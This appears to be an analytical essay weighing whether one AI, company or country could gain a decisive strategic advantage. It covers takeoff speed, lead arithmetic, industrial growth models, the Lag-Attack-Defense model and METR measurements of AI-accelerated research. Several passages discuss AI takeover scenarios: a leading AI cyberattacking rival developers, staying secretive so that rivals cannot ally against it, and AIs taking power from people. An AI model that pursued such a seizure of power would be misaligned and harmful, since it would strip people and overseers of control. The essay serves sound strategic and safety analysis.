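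Suppose two AIs improve at the same rate and the leader is three months ahead. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Training a successor now commonly takes three to six months, so according to the essay, a leader in a close race would probably complete only a few rounds of training before others follow. It would probably also take too long to gain power over rivals by accumulating money or winning elections. A cyberattack on rival developers looks like the quickest option.

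A leader that fails to win at once has to deal with everybody else. In strategy games where conquering land makes a player better at conquering more, the leading player usually wins against a computer, but human opponents see this coming and form an alliance. Similarly, an AI that could defeat any single rival might lose to several together.

An alliance works only if its members notice the threat and agree to act in time, which a sufficiently secretive AI could prevent. The author expects large AIs to avoid much of the bureaucracy and infighting that weaken human empires, so a leader might keep growing for longer than any empire has. An AI that could learn new skills without retraining would also shorten the delays. He thinks a world of many AIs is more likely, but that confidence about it would be foolhardy.

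He notes that several developers are now close together and that people increasingly assume this will continue. The single-winner view also predicts a race before somebody wins, so the current race is weak evidence against that view.

### The premises this case needs

Power stays spread among many only if ideas spread quickly, no single insight is decisive, and rivals can defend themselves. The first two conditions can partly substitute for each other. The transformer was an unusually important insight, but everyone could read about it, so it did not leave its inventors in control. An equally important discovery that stayed secret might have had a very different effect, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the industry has been moving away from open sharing. How far other developers are behind the leader has to be measured, and whether they would act independently is a separate question.

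Rivals who are three months behind must be able to defend themselves, because they can catch up only if their computers, staff and models survive those three months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them, as Google has done with open-source software. This is a good reason to expect defenders to keep up with attackers of similar ability, but much weaker evidence that they could keep up with an attacker eight times as capable.

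## The case that a country or company could dominate without a sudden jump

A single winner might emerge even if AI progress is gradual. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others until it produced over 99% of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

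### Why accelerating growth favours the largest economy

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at 3% a year, the American economy will still be eight times as large a century later.

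Growth is superexponential if the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant that is the same for every country. At any moment, an economy that follows this equation is growing at a rate of *k* times its current output. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms.

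Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, *k* is 1/6000, and *t* is in years. The larger economy initially grows at 1% a year and the smaller at about 0.67%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | about 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy keeps growing and always stays 50 years behind the larger one, but that 50-year lag produces a wider and wider gap in output. By year 99 the larger economy is growing 100% a year and the smaller one about 2%. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so real growth would have to depart from it before then.

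A leader could also come to dominate with less extreme growth than in the last row. Davidson gives the example of a leader with an economy 50% larger than its rival's, which at 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Doubling every two years would be extremely fast by historical standards, but much slower than the takeoffs of days or weeks in Bostrom's argument.

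### Whether growth would accelerate that much

If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could manufacture workers, which it cannot do now. It could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Davidson expects this feedback loop, together with the existing ones, to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise.

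Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the speed of the loop from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced the workers with robots but kept the production methods of 2017. Physical output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays. Robots and chips made up such a small part of the total that even a tenfold increase in their cost barely changed the result. The first doubling of overall production would take several years, because hardly any of the robots exist yet. *The Industrial Explosion* gives a similar figure, with fully automated factories copying themselves about once a year using current physical technology.

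Davidson's argument depends on the growth rate itself continuing to rise, whereas these estimates are of very fast exponential growth. Binder points out that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But if both countries keep doubling every year, the leader will still have four times the production a decade later. The ratio keeps rising only if new technology keeps shortening the doubling time. Davidson finds it plausible that physical infrastructure could double in weeks at the limits of technology, but nobody has evidence about this comparable to Binder's tables.

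A country could also pull ahead under exponential growth by saving and reinvesting more of its output. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months and is eight times its original size after five years, while one that reinvests everything is 32 times its original size. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue at Forethought that authoritarian countries might sustain higher savings rates and be more willing to ignore environmental rules. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill at Forethought, also discusses whether such countries could achieve industrial dominance even if another country reached human-level AI first.

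Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow at 2.5% a year, compared with standard forecasts of about 2%. Economists on average gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, the 3.5% growth rate in that scenario would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%. At 3.5% growth, a 14-year lead makes an economy about 1.6 times as large, so a leader that started 50% larger would have gained almost nothing.

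The survey does not directly contradict Binder, because it refers to "many" tasks, not all of them. Binder's complaint that economists usually avoid his question by denying its premise seems fair. So does the complaint of a reader who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, that in his analyses Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

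Automation might not have to be complete, though. Binder reasons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. In the example above, 20-fold growth would already take the larger economy from 60% of the total to about 92%.

### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves, start with three quarters of world output and outgrow it. The United States could not easily bargain for a larger share either, since without a deal it would gradually become irrelevant.

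A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Above that threshold, it could refuse all trade or accept only deals that preserved its advantage.

Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly take the United States past 50% of world output. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output had a similar eightfold rise relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 73%. The same increase would take China from 20% to two thirds.

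Britain's rise is a weak precedent. It took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution, and left Britain far short of a majority of world output. An economy that starts at 1% can also multiply its share by selling to the other 99%, which is harder for an economy that is already the world's largest.

A bloc of allies would not need such a rise, since Davidson puts the United States and its allies above 50% already. But his rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Australia, the smallest of them, left.

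A thin majority also takes much longer to become overwhelming. Under Davidson's equation, an economy that starts with 60% of world output has to grow about 200-fold to reach 99%, but one that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold. In the second case, world output would by then be about 1,200 times today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans produce energy equal to roughly 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would equal about 12% of that sunlight. Growth could easily slow before then.

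The 50% threshold rests on the assumption that everyone outside the leading bloc trades freely with one another. If the outsiders split into hostile groups, the leader would only have to be larger than the largest group, so the threshold could be lower than Davidson suggests.

### Depending on other countries' products

No country makes everything it needs to grow. Advanced chips, for instance, go through many specialised steps in different countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would be very costly and therefore unlikely.

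He does not think this would save the other countries. Suppose a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and could then outgrow the rest. Because it could credibly threaten to break off trade, it might negotiate a deal that avoided the losses and still let it pull ahead. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell but the rest of the world grew more slowly. Once economies doubled every few weeks, a few weeks of slower growth would seem minor compared with lasting dominance.

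The example depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost only one third of theirs, its share would fall to about 43%, and the others could outgrow it. Countries that control essential steps in production might well lose less than the country that has to replace them. The leader would also have to take the loss before growth became extremely fast, or else wait and give others time to copy its technology.

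### Copying

Technological diffusion is the objection Davidson takes most seriously. Followers can copy technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. He thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build, because it included a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Foreign developers can also learn from the output of any AI they can pay to use, and can buy chips and robots and take them apart.

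The leader's own companies would spread its technology abroad. Davidson imagines a United States with an enormous supply of AI labour, while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies would make the most money by combining their AI labour with those foreign resources. Their AIs might show German workers how to use German machines to build advanced robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the profit.

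Each such sale makes both firms richer, but it also lets the rest of the world learn how the technology works. An American company has no reason to care about America's share of future world output, so the government would have to forbid sales that its companies wanted to make. The ban would make the country poorer, at least at first, and some customers would turn to Chinese AI. Shutting out friendly democracies for the sake of dominance would also offend many Americans.

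American companies might get around some of these obstacles by gradually buying up foreign factories, or by instructing their AIs not to help foreign firms copy American products. Davidson raises both possibilities but does not settle either.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. A small group that had seized control of the government might make that effort. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to do so against authoritarian countries, by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop the leader from passing 90% of world output.

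Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks that a modest lead could be decisive even in a slower takeoff, objected in the comments that far less would leak once AIs did the research, because people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If the leading country were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, its products would be obsolete by the time foreign engineers had worked out how to make them. He also thought, as Bostrom did, that AIs could keep secrets better than human staff.

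Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but he thought companies gave away more through sales and publications than through spies. He added that foreign firms would also have powerful AI to help them copy. Kokotajlo answered that an AI several months behind the best would still be too slow. Davidson conceded that this was plausible if the leader had a six-month head start in a very fast software explosion. But he expected other countries to obtain roughly equal AI once software progress slowed, perhaps with many years of industrial growth still to come.

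They therefore disagree mainly about how quickly industry would expand after the leader gained its advantage in software. Kokotajlo's objection is good, but it is strongest when research runs 100 times faster than normal. If AI makes research only a few times faster, people elsewhere have much longer to study each new product, and diffusion remains a serious obstacle.

### Whether allies would stay together

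A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would also set a precedent that some of its members could use against the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If everyone expects this, they might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind.

Davidson gives several reasons why this might not stop them. Members might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use to exclude the others. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. He finds the last two reasons most convincing.

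The point about government is convincing for a country but does not apply to an alliance, which would be the easier way to reach 50%. An alliance would have to rely on shared ideology, which can change, or on binding commitments, which depend on technology that nobody has built. If both failed and the splits continued, six more rounds would reduce the 51 people to two. The precedent may therefore discourage the first split, but it would make extreme concentration more likely if that split happened anyway.

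An alliance that outgrew everyone else would be a singleton only if its members created a common authority. A single country might be one if it could use its larger economy to control other countries. According to podcast notes from Forethought, having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Nuclear deterrence makes it doubtful that a larger economy generally brings such dominance, since the American economy is vastly larger than North Korea's and the United States cannot simply dictate to North Korea. Even if the leading country overcame deterrence, the outcome would be an AI singleton only if the AIs running its economy also took power from its people.

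### Making a temporary lead permanent in space

Superexponential growth cannot continue forever, because the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing. Countries still using older methods would then catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by seizing resources while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever collected most of the rest would have far more energy than anyone confined to the planet.

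The leader could keep its dominance by claiming only a share of resources proportional to its output. Suppose it produced 90% of the world's output and claimed 90% of the solar system's energy. It would keep that 90% even after everyone else had learned to build equally good machines, because no comparable source of energy would be left nearby.

It is less clear whether a country with 60% of world output could take 90% or more of the energy. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist, although Davidson thinks the leader might be able to credibly promise not to interfere with them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful largely because of that land. They think claiming territory in space would be harder if international law clearly prohibited it, because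 other countries would be more likely to intervene early.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that there is a first-mover advantage in space. A country or company could mine asteroids to build solar collectors around the Sun, then use the power from those collectors to mine more material and build more of them. In the essay's model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years, so a rival that began four years late would need to spend $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million. The essay also gives about a 20% chance that the first mover could disguise the project as ordinary asteroid mining for a while.

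A large country could afford forty billion dollars, although the cost of catching up would keep rising. One commenter doubted there would be even a year's gap, because everyone with the technology would know that waiting was ruinous. Another thought permanent control by one actor was unlikely, because sending power over such distances would be difficult and radiation would cause constant damage. A third suspected that Earth had so much room for growth that somebody might win there first, in which case space would add little.

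A first mover could do more with a small lead if it could stop others from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* considers whether a country might do this by filling orbits with debris. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* argues that debris alone would probably not be enough, because rockets could carry better shielding, though this would add a large but manageable amount of weight. Other ways of blocking launches may be more effective, and militaries have probably already considered some of them for use against missiles.

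### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson applies the same reasoning to a single company. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it might keep for a time by buying up most of the world's AI chips. AI would by then do nearly all of the world's mental labour, so the company would control that labour, but it would still lack factories, machines and robots.

Davidson estimates that the rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, based on world output of $100 trillion a year and four dollars of capital for each dollar of output. No company could buy that much. A company trying to dominate would have to start with a smaller amount of capital that could copy itself, and overtake everyone else before a competitor built equally good AI.

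He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. The result is extremely sensitive to the doubling time.

| Time for capital to double | Capital after nine months, starting from $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| One month | $512 trillion |
| Two months | about $23 trillion |
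| Three months | $8 trillion |
| One year | about $1.7 trillion |

Starting with more money would help little. If capital doubled every month, a company that began with $3 trillion would finish about a month and a half sooner than one that began with $1 trillion. If capital doubled once a year, as Binder estimates for existing production methods, the company that began with $1 trillion would need its monopoly to last almost nine years.

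Davidson originally thought capital was unlikely to double every month, because he expected it to double about once a year when AI first reached human level. He later revised the essay because he decided he should have considered the much more capable AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion. Such an AI might design machines that copied themselves far faster, so he now finds the scenario more plausible. But the revision also makes the scenario less gradual, because the company would first need an explosion in software and then an extremely fast one in industry.

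Energy might limit the industrial explosion. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argued that its estimates of the fastest possible doubling time could be much too short for solar-powered factories. Solar panels take energy to make, and a factory that powers its own growth has to recover that energy before it can double again.

A company can refuse every deal that would help competitors catch up, whereas a government has to restrain many separate firms that each profit from selling. Davidson therefore expects diffusion to be less of a problem for a company than for a country. He still thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, partly because its government would have strong security reasons to intervene as soon as it began building industry on that scale.

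## Whether a faster takeoff helps the leader

A three-month lead is worth much more in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, as long as it stays at three months. In the earlier example, it made the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival when capability doubled every six months, and eight times as capable when it doubled every month. In general,

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

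so halving the doubling time helps the leader exactly as much as doubling its lead would. But a lead may shrink when everything speeds up. If progress became ten times as fast and the lead fell from three months to nine days, the ratio between the two AIs would stay the same. Speed therefore helps the leader only if the lead shrinks by a smaller factor than the doubling time does.

Measured progress has been nearer the slow end of this range. METR tracks an AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can finish, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. With a three-month lead, the leader's horizon would be 1.3 times as long as its rival's at the older rate and 1.8 times as long at the newer rate. For a horizon eight times as long at the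 newer rate, it would need a lead of almost 11 months. Nobody knows how time horizon translates into the ability to defeat a rival, so an AI with a horizon 1.8 times as long may be much more or much less than 1.8 times as good at it.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a modest lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even if AI progress was gradual, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough for a single project or AI to gain the ability to take over the world. He assumed, as Christiano expected, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would still gain this ability, whether or not it used it, though many people thought such a takeoff ruled out a lone winner.

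He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and later ships did the same to them. He estimated that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. He concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Thirty years of progress would take three years if progress became 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years if it became 100 times as fast.

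The history is less convincing than it looks, because a 30-year lead may be enough to win most battles but not to control the world. A German army sent back 30 years to 1910 would have needed far more fuel, ammunition and spare parts than the industry of the time could have supplied, and it might have run out of petrol before conquering very much. The United States also had a huge technological advantage over the Taliban and still lost the war in Afghanistan.

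Contrary to the usual objection, Kokotajlo argued that one project could get so far ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined, because the leader can use every public idea as well as the ones it keeps secret. A project that discovers only a small share of all new ideas can still have access to more ideas than anyone else.

The leader would also have to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, as he also argued in his later exchange with Davidson. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he thought a whole economy was much leakier than an AI project. He also thought the leader would not need to sell its discoveries, because investors, a parent company or a government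 could support it for several years.

In his scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in takeoff, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from one year to six months. He wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of progress at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that pace, though, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. The lead therefore reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

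### Why a shared speed-up shortens the lead

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious flaw. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart and accelerate in the same way, the distance between them grows but the second car stays three seconds behind. Two projects that keep all their discoveries secret are like these cars. The comparison fits real projects much less well, because they get many of their ideas from the same public research.

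His example is a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. Suppose it gains 100 useful ideas a month, while a rival gains only the 90 public ones. A 12-month lead is then 1,080 ideas for the rival to catch up on. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 900 ideas a month and can cover those 1,080 in 1.2 months. The leader now discovers 100 secret ideas a month, but at that rate it would need more than eight years to build its lead back up to 12 months.

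Kokotajlo still thought the lead an actor needs for world domination shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. The following example applies this to a project that began with a one-year lead.

| Speed compared with the Industrial Revolution | Lead needed | Lead if it stays at one year | Lead if it shrinks in proportion to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 30 times | 1 year | 1 year | 12 days |
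| 100 times | about 4 months | 1 year | 4 days |

If the lead stays at one year as progress speeds up, it becomes sufficient once progress is 30 times as fast. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the speedup, it is always a thirtieth of what the leader needs. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

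This greatly weakens his original argument, but the result depends on how much of the leader's progress is its own. If the leader in the example made 30% of its discoveries itself, it could rebuild its 12-month lead in about two years. Kokotajlo thought that a company with about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage. He still expected leaks to speed up less than research, so he thought such an advantage was probably more likely this time than during earlier accelerations. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in a gradual takeoff, but did not think a company could.

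Time may also be the wrong measure of a lead. An army with 1,080 useful inventions that its enemy lacks has that advantage even if the enemy could catch up quickly, and a war might end before the enemy caught up. Kokotajlo accepted that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, and called his model rough. If it does depend on that, a shared speed-up harms the leader less than his correction implies.

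### A model in which takeoff speed cancels out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the length of takeoff makes no difference to whether one AI wins. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model, two AIs go through the same process at different times. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second tries to have a defence ready by then. An attack permanently disempowers an opponent that hasn't finished its defence and always fails against one that has. Whether an AI would want to attack is a separate question.

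The model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time, *TT*, runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence. It may end before the AI is superintelligent.
- Lag time, *LT*, is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time, *AT*, is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack once its takeoff is over.
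- Defence time, *DT*, is how long the second AI needs to plan and set up its defence once its takeoff is over.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the earliest possible attack comes at *TT* + *AT*. The second AI starts later, so its earliest defence comes at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. The first AI wins if it attacks before the defence is ready:

*TT* + *AT* < *LT* + *TT* + *DT*

Takeoff time appears on both sides, so subtracting it leaves

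*AT* < *LT* + *DT*

If a leader is one month ahead and needs three weeks to attack, and its rival needs one week to defend itself, the leader wins whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years.

Because the second AI starts late, it can lose even if defence is much quicker than attack. The leader is certain to win if either the defence or the lag lasts longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use these conditions to find a minimum probability that one AI wins. In their example, someone is confident that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days, and expects defence to take about half as long as attack.

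| Order from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the first AI win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 20% | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 4% | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 4% | Depends on the exact times |

The first four rows add up to 92%, so the first AI has at least a 92% chance of winning. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that an attack takes less time than the lag. Somebody who doubts that an AI could permanently disable its rivals, and any governments protecting them, within days would get a very different answer.

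The other example gives each duration an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the duration is. The durations could be in days, and all three follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.3% |

In the second row, lag and defence together average 18 days, 12 fewer than the attack takes, so the leader wins only if the estimates are wrong by an unusually large amount. But nobody could know these durations to within a few days in advance. If the standard deviations were 7 days for the lag and 12 for the attack, the leader's chance of winning would rise from 0.3% to about 19%.

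Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attack will be quicker than defence. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws that are equally easy to find, and the attacker and defender each have time to find one. The defender has only a 1% chance of repairing the flaw that the attacker finds. With enough effort, however, the defender could repair nearly all of the flaws, and the attacker would then struggle to find any. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large investments may favour defence, and a contest between superintelligences would presumably involve very large ones.

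### How speed can still matter

The arithmetic is correct, but takeoff time cancels out only because of several assumptions, none of which seems safe.

One is that both AIs take the same time to complete takeoff. If they do not, the condition becomes

*AT* < *LT* + *DT* + (second AI's takeoff time − first AI's takeoff time)

If followers can copy the leader, a faster takeoff helps the leader by leaving them less time to do it. A follower that starts six months behind might, by copying, finish its takeoff in three quarters of the time the leader takes. In a ten-year takeoff, it would save two and a half years and finish well ahead of the leader. In a two-week takeoff, it would save only three and a half days and finish almost six months behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that a developer that works hard to make its AI safe may end up with a slower or less capable one, which could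 help either the leader or the follower.

In the model, attack and defence times also don't depend on the speed of takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that both would be shorter if the AIs were already very advanced when takeoff ended, and a fast takeoff might well produce such AIs. Suppose attack takes 12 months, defence takes three and the lag is three. The leader loses, because the attack takes longer than the six months of lag and defence combined. If AIs act four times as fast, attack takes three months and defence about three weeks. The leader then wins if the lag is still three months, but loses if the lag also falls to a quarter.

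The least realistic assumption is probably that the second AI cannot prepare any defence until its takeoff is complete. In a ten-year takeoff, an AI a month from the end could presumably repair software flaws, as could the people around it. Suppose instead that it can start preparing its defence halfway through takeoff. With a lag of six months, an attack time of one month and a defence time of two, the defence is ready eight months plus half the takeoff time after the leader's takeoff begins. The attack comes at one month plus the whole takeoff time, so the leader wins only if takeoff lasts less than 14 months.

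This is close to the argument in Hendrycks's textbook that an AI that suddenly pulled ahead could stop others from following. It depends on defence needing less ability than attack, since the effect would disappear if the leader could also attack halfway through takeoff. Defence seems likely to need less ability, at least when the defender is a state with a large army and nuclear weapons. People already repair software and disconnect important computers, but nobody has permanently disabled a great power in a surprise attack.

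In the model, the size of the leader's capability advantage doesn't affect the outcome. An AI eight times as capable as its rival gets the same result as one 1.4 times as capable if the attack, defence and lag times are the same. Economists who study conflict often use formulas in which the stronger side is more likely, but not certain, to win. In the simplest, a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. A leader three months ahead would then have a 59% chance if capability doubled every six months and an 89% chance if it doubled every month. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if outcomes depended on relative capability, as Bostrom thought.

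The textbook's claim that speed favours a single winner therefore holds conditionally. In each of these cases, the leader benefits because its lag stays the same while something else gets shorter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves think the lag could be long if capability grows in unpredictable jumps. A fast takeoff might come with a long lag if a secret discovery caused it, but an equally fast one might come with a very short lag if everybody is using the same published methods on similar chips.

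### How fast progress is now

The most detailed outside evidence about a leading developer comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled in speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

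METR based the public part of its estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

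If capability used to double every six months and progress becomes twice as fast, it will double every three months. A developer with a three-month lead would then be 2 times as capable as its rival, up from 1.4 times. If the speed-up is anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, the ratio would be between 1.6 and 2.8. This is a real advantage, but much smaller than the factor of eight that the same lead would give if capability doubled every month.

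Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up of the researchers themselves must be much larger. She reasons that progress comes from both better software and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. If compute used to contribute half as much growth as software, for example, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

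Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the output of ideas without more compute takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the required speed-up keeps growing. Cotra estimates the required speed-up at roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty, and compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up, 12-fold, from using internal models.

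A tenfold speed-up would be very alarming if only one developer had it. Competitors cannot use Anthropic's internal models, but some have strong models of their own. METR assessed only one company, so its assessment cannot show how far that company is ahead of the others.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was still working under human supervision. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that AI "leads" when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, and "collaborates" when it works alongside people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important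 parts of model training by itself, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its private estimate was only slightly below a doubling, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

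On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The statement is partly a forecast, because Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

After progress has doubled in speed once, it may stay at the new rate or keep accelerating. One doubling makes a short lead somewhat more valuable, but several more in quick succession could make it decisive.

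Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the acceleration can sustain itself. He agrees that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that impressive increases in what AI can do bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down.

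In September 2026, Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the data. METR's November findings count against that part of his case, but much less against the rest, since AI could make researchers several times as productive without making the next improvement come any sooner. Cotra also thinks that ideas are getting harder to find, so the two disagree mainly about whether AI will improve quickly enough to make up for it. She thinks the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

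Forethought's central estimate was that the software loop is slightly stronger than it needs to be to sustain itself. Naam's estimate is far below that, though he admits that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Estimates this far apart don't justify confidence in either an explosion or a levelling off.

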